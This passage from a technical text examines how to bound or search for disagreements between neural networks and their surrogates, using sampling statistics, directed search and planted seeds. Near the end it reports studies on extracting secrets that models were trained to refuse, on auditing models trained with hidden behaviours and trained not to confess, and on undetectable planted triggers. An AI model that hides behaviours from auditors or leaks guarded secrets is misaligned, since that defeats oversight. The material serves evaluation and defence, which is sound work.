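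In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso raise a similar concern about reward models, which score another model's outputs during training. If researchers edit a reward model to fit human values better, the model being trained may find situations where the edit fails. They call the concern speculative because nobody yet relies on circuits for such safety measures.

An opponent who already knows a disagreement doesn't need to draw candidates. In the 40-bit example, someone who knows the 24 key bits can submit a matching string every time, so f and g will disagree on every input submitted. Making D smaller can only make a disagreement harder to find, and doesn't reduce this rate unless D becomes empty.

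### The size of the gap

A disagreement rate measures how often outputs differ by more than τ, but ignores how far past τ they go. If the output gap is at most B, a disagreement rate of ε limits the average gap to at most τ + εB. Some measures of the gap, such as the KL divergence common in circuit research, have no maximum, so even a very low disagreement rate puts no limit on the average.

A tester can learn more by recording the gaps themselves. The tester can then legitimately fix the rate in advance and let the sample determine the tolerance τ, although choosing τ after seeing the results is normally a mistake. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso do this by looking for a value that, with high confidence, is at least the true 95th or 99th percentile of the gap.

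Let a be the percentile written as a fraction, such as 0.99. The tester sorts n independent gaps from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank r = ⌈(a + m)n⌉, where m is a safety margin and the brackets mean rounding up. This value is too low only if at least r of the n gaps fall below the true percentile. Each gap does so with probability a, so the confidence is

1 − δ = Σ C(n, i) a^i (1 − a)^(n−i), summing over i from 0 to r − 1.

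The paper compares the number of draws this exact formula requires with the numbers from two simpler inequalities.

| Percentile | Confidence | Margin (percentage points) | Exact | Chernoff | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 95% | 1 | 1,282 | 2,659 | 14,979 |
| 95th | 99% | 1 | 2,437 | 4,088 | 23,026 |
| 95th | 95% | 4 | 59 | 122 | 937 |
| 99th | 95% | 0.5 | 1,049 | 1,937 | 59,915 |
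| 99th | 99% | 0.5 | 1,736 | 2,978 | 92,104 |
| 99.9th | 99.9% | 0.05 | 31,236 | 44,987 | 13,815,511 |

With 1,049 draws, the tester reports the sixth-largest gap and can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of inputs have a larger one. With 59 draws and the wide margin, the tester reports the largest gap. This is another form of the clean-sample bound, which also requires 59 clean draws to show a disagreement rate of at most 5%. A wider margin requires fewer draws, but the reported gap is likely to be further above the true percentile.

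The paper applies the method to the GPT-2 circuits for completing names and years, and to a third circuit that predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. For each circuit, the test measured KL divergence on a combined set of 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 corrupted inputs.

| | Names | Python documentation | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.15 | 3.91 | 2.09 |
| 99th percentile | 9.25 | 8.03 | 4.23 |
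| 99.99th percentile | 12.25 | 10.58 | 4.91 |
| Maximum | 14.64 | 12.07 | 5.31 |

On the names and documentation tasks, the maximum is more than five standard deviations above the mean. In the worst pair for names, Tiffany and Sean went to the house and Sean gave away a basketball, and the task is to predict who received it. The network outputs "Tiffany" and the circuit outputs "them". According to the paper, the worst cases often involve romantic objects. Six of the worst ten involve a kiss or a necklace, but the other four involve a basketball. On the documentation task, seven of the worst ten pairs share one corrupted input. In most of those seven, it leads the circuit to output "file", even though the function being documented has no such parameter.

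The absolute divergence values are puzzling. In two of the ten worst pairs for names, the circuit's top answer matches the network's, yet the divergence is above 13. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, so the top choice must have a probability of at least 1 in 50,000. If the network was nearly certain of that choice, the divergence should be no more than about 11. Comparisons between the scores are probably more reliable than the scores themselves.

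Despite the paper's title, these figures come from random sampling, so 14.64 is only the largest gap in the sample, and a search for large gaps might find a larger one. The million pairs are also not independent, because each input appears in a thousand of them. The top 0.1% of the sample is only a thousand pairs, so a single unusual sentence can have a large effect on it. The paper acknowledges the dependence and suggests treating the sample as 1,000 independent draws. This gives about 93% confidence for the 99th percentile, with a margin of half a percentage point. To apply the exact formula strictly, a tester could use 1,000 pairs that share no sentences.

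An appendix repeats the test with a million independently drawn pairs, in which the corrupted sentence keeps details such as the place and the object. The mean divergence for names falls from 5.15 to 0.59, but the maximum is still 8.83, about 15 times the mean. The worst pair listed in the appendix has a divergence of 7.07, so one of the two figures must be wrong. On most of the listed pairs, the circuit outputs the giver's name instead of the recipient's. The circuit does much better on average in this version, but the average is even less informative about the worst inputs.

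A circuit can get an extreme error score on a prompt even when its output is close to the network's. Wu and colleagues examine a different measure, which divides the circuit's change in preference between two prompts by the network's change. The ratio can be huge if the network's preference hardly changes. On one prompt the error was 0.267 for a circuit with 31 connections but about 80 for a larger one. They found that extreme scores usually occurred where the denominator was close to zero, and that the gap before division tended to be smaller on those prompts. This may account for some of the very large percentages that Miller and colleagues found on individual prompts. It doesn't explain the large KL divergences, which aren't calculated by this kind of division.

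Average gap and disagreement rate can also rank two surrogates in opposite orders. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits of equal size on four language-model tasks. It scored each circuit by its average KL divergence on 100 prompts and, for most tasks, by how often it gave the network's answer on 100 others. Among circuits found by four automated methods, the circuit with the lower average divergence gave worse answers in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

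The loss from these wrong choices was usually small, averaging one or two percentage points. One point is one prompt in a hundred, so some of the wrong choices may be due to chance. The losses were much larger when researchers deliberately altered known circuits and replaced all outside signals with zeros. On the years task, choosing by divergence under these conditions selected the worse circuit in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

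Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals partly to replacing signals from outside the circuit, which gives the circuit inputs it would never receive inside the network. Restoring some of the original signals reversed the wrong preference in 96 of 100 selected cases. However, their measure of answer quality also replaces outside signals, with values from other prompts, so it can't show which circuit is closer to the network when nothing is replaced. Their results are still a good reason to choose between surrogates by the quantity the user cares about, whether that is the average gap or the number of changed answers.

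### When the rate is the right quantity

These objections matter little to a user who cares about average behaviour under a stable distribution. Suppose a company replaces an expensive network with a surrogate for routine queries, saving one cent per query, and each disagreement costs one dollar to fix. Over a million queries, the company saves $10,000. If the disagreement rate is bounded at 0.1%, it can expect to lose at most $1,000 of that to disagreements. Finding a disagreement through directed search would not change this calculation, because the bound already allows for a thousand of them. The company can also check whether the distribution has changed by running both models on a sample of a few hundred recent queries.

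Even in safety engineering, the argument against testing applies more to extreme claims than to measurement in general. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He warns that engineers who only follow standards that don't require such figures may miss opportunities to reduce risk. Strigini notes that writing out a probabilistic argument in full can show that a claim is outlandish but that a more modest version might be provable. The claim that the disagreement rate is at most 0.1%, based on 3,000 draws without a disagreement from the inputs the surrogate will actually receive, is similarly modest.

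## Searching for disagreements by optimisation

A directed search uses the gap between f and g on each input to choose the next one. If they differ even slightly more on one input than on another, the search continues from the first. It stops when the gap exceeds the tolerance τ or the budget runs out. This can sometimes find disagreements far too rare for random sampling to hit.

*TensorFuzz* (2018) compared a network that classifies handwritten digits with a copy that stores its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. The two gave the same label to all 10,000 test images, so with 95% confidence they disagree on at most about 0.03% of such images. A search then made small random changes to test images and kept the versions that produced new patterns of activity inside the network. For 70% of the images it started from, it found a version that the two networks labelled differently, without changing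 any pixel by more than 0.4. The same number of random changes without this guidance produced no new disagreements.

A tester sets up a search by choosing an objective, which is the number to increase, and a set of moves that turn one input into the next. The tester also decides when to switch to a new starting point, and confirms each disagreement the search finds by running both models on that input.

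### The objective

For models that output numbers, the obvious objective is the output gap, ‖f(x) − g(x)‖. Labels are harder to work with, because two labels either match or don't, and a match gives no indication of how close the models are to disagreeing. Most networks compute a score for every label and then pick the highest, so the tester can use the scores instead. If g gives the input x the label c, a suitable objective is

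J(x) = max f_j(x) − f_c(x), taking the maximum over all labels j other than c,

where f_j(x) is the network's score for label j. J is negative while the network also prefers c, rises as another label catches up, and becomes positive when the network's label differs from the surrogate's.

This objective works even when g is a decision tree that outputs only a label, but then it can't guide the search towards disagreements that arise because g's label changes. If a small change to x crosses one of the tree's thresholds and changes g's label but not f's, J jumps from negative to positive, and its earlier values don't indicate where the threshold is.

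The objective should also measure the kind of disagreement the tester cares about. On the GPT-2 task of completing years, the circuit and the network still gave the same top answer on the pairs with the largest KL divergence. A search that maximises KL divergence would tend towards such pairs, wasting effort if the tester only needs the top answers to match.

### Moves

If the inputs are continuous, such as pixel values, the search can follow the gradient of J, which is the direction in which a small change to the input raises J fastest. From the input x_t, it moves to

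x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + η ∇J(x_t)),

where η is the step size and Π brings the result back into the domain if the step has left it, for instance by limiting each pixel to its legal range. One backward pass through the network gives the derivative for every pixel at once, so each step is cheap. The search stops making progress at a local peak, where every small change lowers J, and it gets no direction at all where J is constant. It can therefore miss a disagreement that lies beyond a dip or in the middle of a flat region.

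Trees and automata have no useful gradient, since their outputs are constant except where they jump. *DiverGet* (2022) groups earlier tools for testing neural networks by whether they use gradients, greedy search or gradient-free methods such as genetic algorithms. A gradient-free search needs only the models' outputs, so it works with any surrogate, but it usually takes many more evaluations to find a good direction when inputs have thousands of dimensions. Most of these tools look for errors in a single network, and *DiverGet* finds only a few that look for disagreements between a network and a lower-precision copy.

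For strings, the simplest move changes one symbol and keeps the change if the objective rises. A 20-token prompt to GPT-2 has about a million such neighbours, so a search tries only some of them. Single changes also miss disagreements that need two changes at once. Suppose f accepts balanced brackets at any depth, while g accepts them only up to two deep. The models agree on "(())", which has depth two, and disagree on "((()))", which has depth three. Getting from the first string to the second takes an extra opening bracket and an extra closing one. Adding only one of them unbalances the string, so both models reject it, the objective doesn't rise, and the search discards the change. A move that inserts a matched pair would reach the disagreement, but the tester has to know that pairs matter.

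### Searching through the network's states

Weiss and colleagues use the network's internal states to direct their search. They divide the space of possible state vectors into regions and treat each region as one state of a rough automaton, called an abstraction. The search then steps through the abstraction and the surrogate in parallel, one symbol at a time.

Sometimes f and g give different labels to a string that the search has reached, and the search returns that string. The search may also find two strings, u and v, that lead to the same region of the abstraction but to different states of g. Because g has no redundant states, there is some continuation s that can be added to both strings so that g accepts one extended string and rejects the other. The abstraction predicts the same label for both, so at least one of g and the abstraction is wrong, and running f on the extended strings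 shows which. If g is wrong, the search has found a disagreement. If g is right on both, the region was too coarse, so the search splits it and starts again.

This lets the search find long strings that no sequence of single-symbol improvements would reach. The disagreements it misses depend on how the space is divided into regions. The search begins with one region covering the whole space, so it could easily accept a tiny automaton. To prevent this, Weiss and colleagues make the first split along ten dimensions and supply one string that the network accepts and one that it rejects.

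These measures didn't always work. In one experiment, the network had learned from a language that needs five states, but the search accepted a surrogate with two. Weiss and colleagues report only the average agreement for that surrogate and two others, which was about 93% on random strings of ten symbols. If the other two matched their networks perfectly, the two-state surrogate agreed with its network on only about 79% of the strings. A hundred random strings would almost certainly have exposed a disagreement rate of 21%, since the chance of missing it is 0.79^100, or less than one in ten billion. In the extended version of the paper, Weiss and colleagues added such a check for small languages, so the search tries 100 random strings of up to ten symbols before accepting any surrogate.

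Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud vary the method by dividing the state space with hyperplanes. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, instead ignore the internal states and search using tests alone. Their method won the TAYSIR competition on extracting simple models from RNNs and transformers, so a search can be competitive without access to the internal states.

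### Restarts and budgets

A search that gets stuck can restart from a new random input. The best number of restarts, and the best length for each, depend on the method in ways that are hard to predict. In *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner*, Shu, Liu and colleagues (2020) ran two gradient-free searches against the same image classifiers. The searches looked for wrong answers, so they compared each classifier with the true label instead of a surrogate. A program rendered images of three-dimensional objects, and each search adjusted nine settings, such as the camera angle and the brightness of a lamp, to lower the probability the classifier gave the correct class. One search used reinforcement learning, which makes settings that have worked more likely to be chosen again. The other used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and tries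 the most promising point next.

| Classifier | Search | Start | 100 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Reinforcement learning | 64.0% | 65.9% | 18.9% | 2.3% |
| AlexNet | Bayesian optimisation | 60.1% | 43.6% | 30.0% | 25.4% |
| ResNet34 | Reinforcement learning | 69.0% | 68.6% | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| ResNet34 | Bayesian optimisation | 64.2% | 54.9% | 48.1% | 45.6% |

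The percentages are the average probability of the correct class. After 100 steps, reinforcement learning had made no progress against either classifier, and a tester who stopped there would not have known that it would later reach 2.3%. Bayesian optimisation was ahead at 100 steps but far behind at 500. This is weak evidence about which method is better, because the reinforcement learner updates on batches of 32 samples, so the two methods' steps may not take the same amount of computation. The results do show that a failed search means little unless the method and number of steps are reported.

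Running a search for longer doesn't necessarily help if it tries the wrong kinds of input. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) extracted automata from ordinary software with known error states. One set of runs looked for counterexamples with the W-method, a systematic test that catches every mistake provided the software has at most a chosen number of states more than the surrogate. On the first program, the quickest W-method setting found 19 of 29 error states in four seconds. A far more thorough setting, paired with an older learning algorithm, also found 19, but took 13 hours and 246 million queries. Fuzzing, which mutates inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code, led to all 29 in 21 seconds. The resulting automaton had 334 states, compared with 25 from the W-method runs. On some other programs, though, fuzzing missed error states that the W-method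 found.

Even a suitable search method can miss a disagreement if its time limit is too short. Weiss and colleagues trained a network on strings containing the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters scattered among them. The network classified all 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. After 9.5 seconds, the extraction procedure proposed exactly the automaton for the intended language. After another 85 seconds, the search found "aca11", which the network accepts although it isn't in the language. With a one-minute limit, the search would have found no disagreement with this automaton, and the surrogate would have looked perfect.

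### Confirming a hit

Searches often work on an approximation of the real input or model. A gradient search may end on pixel values that an image file can't store, or on a vector that doesn't correspond to any token, and rounding to the nearest legal input can remove the disagreement. Khmelnitsky and colleagues describe a similar problem with extracting an automaton and then analysing only the automaton. The network may correctly reject a string that the automaton wrongly accepts.

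The remedy is to run the original f and g, in the form that will be used, on the final input. The two outputs show whether f and g disagree there, however the search found the input. A bug in the search can still make it miss disagreements, but it can't make a false one pass this check.

### Why a failed search gives no probability

The clean-sample bound multiplies the probabilities that each draw misses D, which is valid only because the draws are independent and come from P. In a search, each input depends on earlier results and may be very unlikely under P. The bound therefore doesn't apply, and a million search evaluations that find no disagreement can't be treated as a clean random sample of the same size.

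No formula can convert the length of a failed deterministic search into a probability. Suppose a search runs the network f and the surrogate g on inputs x_1 to x_m, finds no disagreement and stops, leaving at least one input x* in the domain untried. Let g* be another surrogate that gives the same output as g everywhere except at x*, where it differs from f by more than τ. The same search on f and g* also starts with x_1 and gets the same outputs, so it chooses the same x_2, and so on up to x_m. The two searches leave identical records, even though g* disagrees with f at x*.

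The argument extends beyond a single input, because a surrogate that disagrees with f on every untried input would produce the same record. In the 40-bit example, a million evaluations leave more than 99.9999% of the domain untried, so the record alone is compatible with almost any disagreement rate.

A random sample is also compatible with such surrogates, but if someone fixes g* before the tester draws the sample, g* will rarely pass the test if its disagreement rate is high. With a deterministic search, g* passes every time, however often the tester repeats the search.

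The argument applies to a search that gets information about the models only from the inputs it tries. Gradients at those inputs don't help, because g* can equal g in a small region around each one. A method that analyses all the parameters of both models might rule out g*, but that would be an attempt at a proof rather than a search.

A more serious objection is that g* is contrived, and nobody would build a surrogate that is wrong in exactly the places a search overlooked. This has some merit, because if the tester knows that f behaves like an automaton with at most 30 states, most of the contrived alternatives are impossible, and the W-method can exclude the rest with a finite set of strings. But the guarantee then comes from knowing that limit, which testers rarely do for a neural network, and the software experiment shows what happens when the assumed limit is too low. How much a failed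 search should raise confidence depends on how often it would have found a disagreement if one existed, which can't be learned from the record of the failure.

### Searches that use random choices

A randomised search has some probability of finding a disagreement between a fixed pair of models that disagree somewhere. This detection probability, d, is the long-run fraction of searches that would find a disagreement if the tester kept rerunning the search on the same pair with new random choices. It isn't the probability that an input from P lies in D, and the tester doesn't know its value.

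There is also no useful minimum for d that holds for every surrogate. If the search tries m inputs in a domain of N, its probabilities of visiting each input add up to at most m, so at least one input has a probability of m/N or less. If a surrogate disagrees with the network only on that input, the search detects the disagreement with at most that probability. For a million evaluations of 40-bit strings, this limit is less than one in a million for any search method.

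Random restarts can bound the disagreement rate if their starting points are independent draws from P. The starting points are then an ordinary random sample, so if none of the r points shows a disagreement, the rate is at most about 3/r at 95% confidence. If none of the r complete searches finds a disagreement either, the fraction of starting points from which this search would reach one is also at most about 3/r. With 1,000 restarts of 500 steps each, both bounds are 0.3%, but 1,000 plain draws would give the same bound on the rate with a five-hundredth of the evaluations. The other 499,000 evaluations may well find a disagreement if there is one, but if they don't, they don't tighten the bound on the rate.

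### Single-bit changes in the 40-bit example

In the graded version of the 40-bit example, the output gap is the fraction of the 24 key bits that match the pattern. A search can start from a random string, on which about 12 of the key bits match. It flips each bit in turn and runs both models, keeping the flip if the gap grows and undoing it otherwise. Flipping a wrong key bit raises the gap by 1/24, flipping a correct one lowers it by 1/24, and flipping a free bit has no effect. After one pass through the 40 positions, every key bit is correct. The search therefore finds a disagreement in at most 41 evaluations, whereas random sampling needs about 50 million draws for a 95% chance of finding one.

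The search works so well because each key bit contributes to the gap separately, so there are no local peaks. The tester must also be able to measure the gap itself. If the tester can learn only whether the gap exceeds 0.97, every string outside D gives the same answer, and the graded version becomes as hard as the flat one.

In the flat version, the same search does slightly worse than random sampling. The gap is almost always zero at the starting string and after each of the 40 flips, so the search restarts. A round finds a disagreement only if the starting string matches at least 23 of the 24 key bits, which has a probability of 25/2^24. Each round takes 41 evaluations, and 41 random draws would find a disagreement with a probability of about 41/2^24. The search does worse because 16 of its flips change only free bits and so test the same key bits again. It needs about two million restarts,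 or 82 million evaluations, for a 95% chance of finding a disagreement.

A better search couldn't improve much on random draws here. If all 2^24 patterns are equally likely, each evaluation has at most one chance in 2^24 of being the first to succeed, and failed evaluations don't show where to look. Any search therefore needs at least about 16 million evaluations for a 95% chance of finding the right one. A search that fails after a million evaluations practically rules out the graded disagreement, but it is almost as likely as random sampling to have missed the flat one.

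### State abstraction against random strings

In their experiment on balanced brackets, Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from two recurrent networks, a GRU and an LSTM. They used random sampling and their state-based search separately on each network, and limited each extraction to 400 seconds. The random sampler tried up to 1,000 strings of each length, starting with the shortest.

| Network | Search | Counterexamples found | Depth handled | Agreement with the network |
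|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | State abstraction | 10 | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | Random strings | 2 | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | State abstraction | 9 | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | Random strings | 3 | 3 | 94.19% |

The directed search found all ten GRU counterexamples in about 50 seconds. Most were nested brackets with no other characters, each a level deeper than the last. The sampler's third LSTM counterexample took 232 seconds to find and was 24 characters long, with most of its brackets mixed in with irrelevant letters. Short counterexamples are easier to read, and Weiss and colleagues also found that long ones often made the automaton grow very large without generalising well.

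The agreement figures refer to the networks' training sets, which contain many deeply nested strings, but the sampler searched a very different distribution. If it chose symbols uniformly, a string of 20 symbols would have about a 3 in 100,000 chance of being balanced and at least three deep. These are the only strings on which the network disagrees with an automaton that handles depth two, apart from those the network itself gets wrong. A thousand strings of each length up to 20 would have only about a 9% chance of including one.

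The sampler's surrogate for the GRU was therefore nearly perfect on the distribution the sampler drew from, which is why the sampler found no more counterexamples. But the same surrogate disagreed with the network on 13% of the training set, or about 5,800 strings. The experiment is good evidence that directed search finds deeply nested disagreements that uniform sampling misses, but not that it beats sampling from the distribution a user cares about. If the sampler had drawn from the process that generated the training strings, it would have found a disagreement after about eight draws on average.

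Weiss and colleagues also report errors in which the network departs from the language it was supposed to learn. The ninth GRU counterexample was an unbalanced string that the network accepts. In another experiment, a network for recognising simple email addresses had made no errors on 40,000 training and 2,000 test strings, but the directed search found seven strings on which it disagreed with a proposed automaton. The network was wrong and the automaton right on three of them, including "25.net", while the network was right on the other four. All seven count equally as disagreements, since a surrogate is supposed to reproduce the network's mistakes.

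The random sampler found no counterexample for the email network in 400 seconds, apart from the one supplied at the start. The directed search was much better at finding disagreements, but it did not produce a usable surrogate. Its last automaton had 134 states and was about as accurate as random guessing on the training set. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned.

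### When random testing finds more

Random testing did better when Khmelnitsky and colleagues searched for forbidden strings. Each of their specifications is an automaton that accepts every permitted string. They generated 30 random automata with up to 30 states each, trained a network on each automaton, and derived 138 specifications by loosening the automata.

The directed method builds a surrogate of the network and compares it with the specification, which standard algorithms can do exactly. If the surrogate accepts a forbidden string, the method runs the network on that string. If the network accepts it too, the method has found a violation; otherwise, it uses the disagreement to improve the surrogate. If the surrogate accepts no forbidden strings, the method uses random sampling to check whether the network accepts any string that the surrogate rejects. A third method extracts a complete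 surrogate before comparing it with the specification.

| Method | Violations found in 138 cases | Average queries to the network | Average time | Average length of the string found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 286,063 | 92 s | 111 |
| Directed | 109 | 28,318 | 21 s | 11 |
| Extract first, then compare | 30 | 3,701,916 | 444 s | 7 |

Khmelnitsky and colleagues emphasise that the directed method was over four times faster than random testing and used a tenth of the queries. But it also found 13 fewer violations, so in at least 13 cases random testing found a violation and the directed method found none.

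Much of the difference in time and queries probably comes from the stopping rules. Random testing needed 16.6 million draws to declare a network correct, so its 16 unsuccessful runs probably used the full ten minutes. If they all did, they account for about three quarters of the total time, and the successful runs averaged about 25 seconds, close to the directed method's overall average. The directed method's random check used the clean-sample formula, which requires fewer draws and let it stop after about 16,600 if its first surrogate passed. With the same formula, random testing would have used at most about 15,200 queries in a case, fewer than the directed method's average. It would also have missed any violations it found after that point, and the paper doesn't report how many there were.

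The conditions here favoured random testing. The networks only needed 95% accuracy on their training strings, which came from the same kind of distribution as the test strings, so some networks may have made frequent mistakes on the inputs that the sampler drew. Disagreements are harder to find after a surrogate has gone through several rounds of repair, because the common ones have been removed. The bracket experiment shows this change within a single run. For the GRU, the random sampler found its first counterexample in 0.4 seconds, while the directed search took 1.1 seconds. For the second counterexample, the sampler took 32.6 seconds and the directed search took 1.2.

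The directed method's shorter strings also made the network's errors easier to understand. One violation was "abcee", whose first four letters return the extracted automaton to a state it has already visited. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated those four letters up to 100 times before the final "e", and the network wrongly accepted every resulting string. A similar procedure turned 81 of the 109 violations into families of violations.

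## How far a failed search should raise confidence

A search that finds no disagreement between f and g gives some reason to believe that none exists. How much the tester's confidence should rise depends on the detection probability d and the prior p, the probability the tester gave, before searching, to f and g agreeing on the whole domain.

Suppose a team has 1,000 surrogates, and 500 of them match their networks everywhere. A search with d = 0.9 finds a disagreement for 450 of the other 500 and fails on the remaining 550 surrogates. Since 500 of those 550 match, the team can be 91% confident that any one of them matches, up from 50% before the search. With d = 0.2, the search finds disagreements for 100 surrogates and fails on 900, so confidence rises to 56%.

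In general, confidence after a failed search is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

A failed search multiplies the odds of a match, p/(1 − p), by 1/(1 − d), where p is the probability of a match before the search and d is the probability that the search finds a mismatch when f and g don't match. This factor is 10 when d is 0.9 and 1.25 when d is 0.2. The formula assumes that a search always fails when f and g match, which is true if the tester confirms every hit by running both models.

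The prior matters as much as the search. In Hadad and colleagues' experiments, the universal claim held for 46.5% of the circuits that had passed sampling on one image dataset and 9.5% on another. A tester who used these shares as priors and then ran a search with d = 0.9 that failed would be 90% confident in the first case and 51% in the second. For a ten-state automaton used as a surrogate for a large network, a sensible prior may be 0.1%, and the same failed search would raise it only to about 1%. In that case, the tester would do better to check a smaller domain, or only one kind of disagreement, so that a match is a realistic possibility.

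The tester doesn't know which disagreement exists, if any, so d in the formula has to be an average over the disagreements that seem possible, weighted by their plausibility.

### Repeating a search

If d is 0.5, ten failed searches multiply the odds of a match by 2^10, or about a thousand, only if each run has the same chance of finding any disagreement that might exist, whatever the earlier runs did. If some disagreements are easier to find than others, the probability that all k runs miss is the average of (1 − d_i)^k, where d_i is the detection probability for the i-th possible disagreement. This average is at least (1 − d)^k and can be far larger. The table shows the probability that every run misses for three cases in which d averages 0.5.

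| Runs | Every disagreement has d = 0.5 | Half have 0.9, half have 0.1 | Half have 1, half have 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% | 50% |
| 5 | 3% | 30% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% | 50% |

Ten failures raise the odds by a factor of about 1,000 in the first case, 6 in the second and 2 in the third.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models to predict how stroke patients would fare, planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, and asked the language model GPT-6 Astra to audit each copy three times using only the copy's predictions. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and all three misses were on the same copy. If misses were independent, all three runs would miss on only about one copy in 14,000. The second and third runs therefore added nothing, and Liu and Yang treat the result as 24 observations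 instead of 72. The lower bound of their 95% interval for the detection rate is 80%, which supports an odds factor of at least 5. Counting all 72 runs as independent would have raised the lower bound to about 88% and the factor to almost 9.

Running one search for longer also brings diminishing returns. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) trained language models to memorise made-up secrets and refuse requests for them, then ran an automated search for prompts that would reveal them. The search had missed 82% of the secrets after 16 queries per secret, and 51% after 256. If each block of 16 queries had the same independent chance of success, it would have missed only about 4% after 256. Some of the missed secrets may have been impossible to extract, but at least ten were not. For 30 secrets, Feng and Stiller compared the search with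 a complete check of 4,096 prompts of another kind. The search had missed 15 of these secrets, and at least one of the 4,096 prompts revealed the secret in ten of those cases.

A failed search usually adds more confidence if it uses a different method than if it repeats the first, because a different method may be good at finding what the first one misses. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent try to identify the behaviour by talking to the model. With chat alone, the agent identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. When it could also read conversations from a second auditing program, it identified the animal welfare behaviour in 37 runs and the deference in 41. Neither set-up was better on both behaviours,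 so one could still find a behaviour that the other had missed.

### Disagreements beyond every method

Suppose that a share s of the possible disagreements is out of reach of every method the tester has. Even if the tester finds everything else with certainty, d can't exceed 1 − s, so confidence can't exceed

p / (p + (1 − p)s).

With p = 0.5 and s = 0.2, confidence that the surrogate matches the network can rise to at most 0.83. However many searches fail, the odds of a match can grow by at most a factor of 1/s, which is 5 here.

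In the 40-bit example, the single-bit search finds graded disagreements but almost always misses flat ones. Suppose a tester gives a probability of 50% to a match, 40% to a graded disagreement and 10% to a flat one, so that s, the flat share of the probability of disagreement, is 0.2. If the search fails, confidence in a match rises to 0.83 after 41 evaluations, and all the remaining doubt is about a flat disagreement. Another million evaluations have about a 6% chance of finding a flat disagreement if one exists, so if they also fail, confidence rises only to 0.84.

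In this example the limit is the budget, because about 50 million random draws would raise confidence to 0.99. If the strings were longer and the flat condition fixed 80 bits instead of 24, no realistic budget would make a difference. Someone who wanted to hide a disagreement could make s large on purpose. Feng and Stiller cite work showing that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can build a hidden trigger into a classifier that no efficient method can detect. For a surrogate from an honest extraction procedure, s is probably much smaller, but failed searches can't measure it, because it depends on disagreements that every search misses.

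### Measuring detection probability with seeds

A tester can estimate d by planting disagreements and counting how many the search finds. With surrogates, the simplest way is to edit g. The tester might redirect one transition of an automaton, or change the label on one leaf of a decision tree, and then run the search on f and the edited g. Before searching, the tester should confirm on a known input that the edit creates a disagreement. The tester should count only hits on planted inputs, since the search may also find disagreements that existed before the edit.

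If the search finds all n seeds, the tester can say with confidence 1 − δ that d is at least δ^(1/n). This is the same as the clean-sample bound, with missed seeds in place of disagreements. For 20 seeds at 95% confidence, the lower limit on d is 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.86, so a failed search on the real surrogate multiplies the odds of a match by at least 7. If the search finds only 18 of the 20, the limit drops to 0.72 and the factor to about 3.5. Finding all n seeds supports a factor of roughly n/3, so a factor of 100 takes about 300 seeds. That may be practical for a small automaton, but hardly when each search takes a day.

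This reasoning applies only to disagreements that resemble the seeds. In the 40-bit example, a tester who plants 20 graded and 20 flat disagreements, and allows a million evaluations for each, will find all the graded ones and about one of the flat ones. The tester should report these two rates separately, because the overall rate of 21 in 40 is far from both. Readers can then weight each rate by how likely they think that kind of disagreement is.

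Seeds also need to vary in size. In Liu and Yang's study, the one flaw that the language model missed was the smallest of its kind. It reversed a risk factor with an average effect of 0.29 on the log-odds scale, while the other reversed effects ranged from 0.44 to 1.75. In a second experiment, Feng and Stiller knew which of 4,096 prompts revealed each of 30 secrets. A random selection of 256 prompts would miss every revealing prompt for 41% of the secrets on average, which corresponds to an odds factor of only 2.4. About 85% of these expected misses came from 13 secrets that were each revealed by seven or fewer prompts. The same test would have looked much better with seeds that each affect hundreds of inputs.

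Guiding the selection by earlier results didn't help detect a leak. Guided selection had a typical miss rate of 43%, although it found more than four times as many revealing prompts in total as random selection. As with a flat disagreement, earlier results couldn't guide the selection until the first revealing prompt was found. Testers should therefore score a search by whether it finds each seed at all, rather than by how many disagreeing inputs it collects.

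How a behaviour is planted can matter as much as the behaviour itself. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on documents that described it or on conversations that showed it. They also used two methods of training the models not to confess. Averaged over the agent's tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest combination and 22.2% for the hardest. A failed audit would roughly double the odds that a model was clean for the easiest combination, but raise them by less than a third for the hardest. The best tool reached 86.6% on the easiest models, while no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark with only one way of planting behaviours "risk[s] building false confidence".

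Testing on artificially simple seeds can even rank two searches in the wrong order. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break defences meant to stop small changes to an image from fooling a classifier. One agent broke 75% of the defences that had been rewritten as teaching exercises, but 13% of those in their original research code. Another broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the originals. A tester who had used the exercises as seeds would have chosen the first agent, which was worse on the original code, and credited it with an odds factor of 4 when its factor on that code was about 1.15. Newer agents would probably score higher on both sets.

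### Who should plant the seeds

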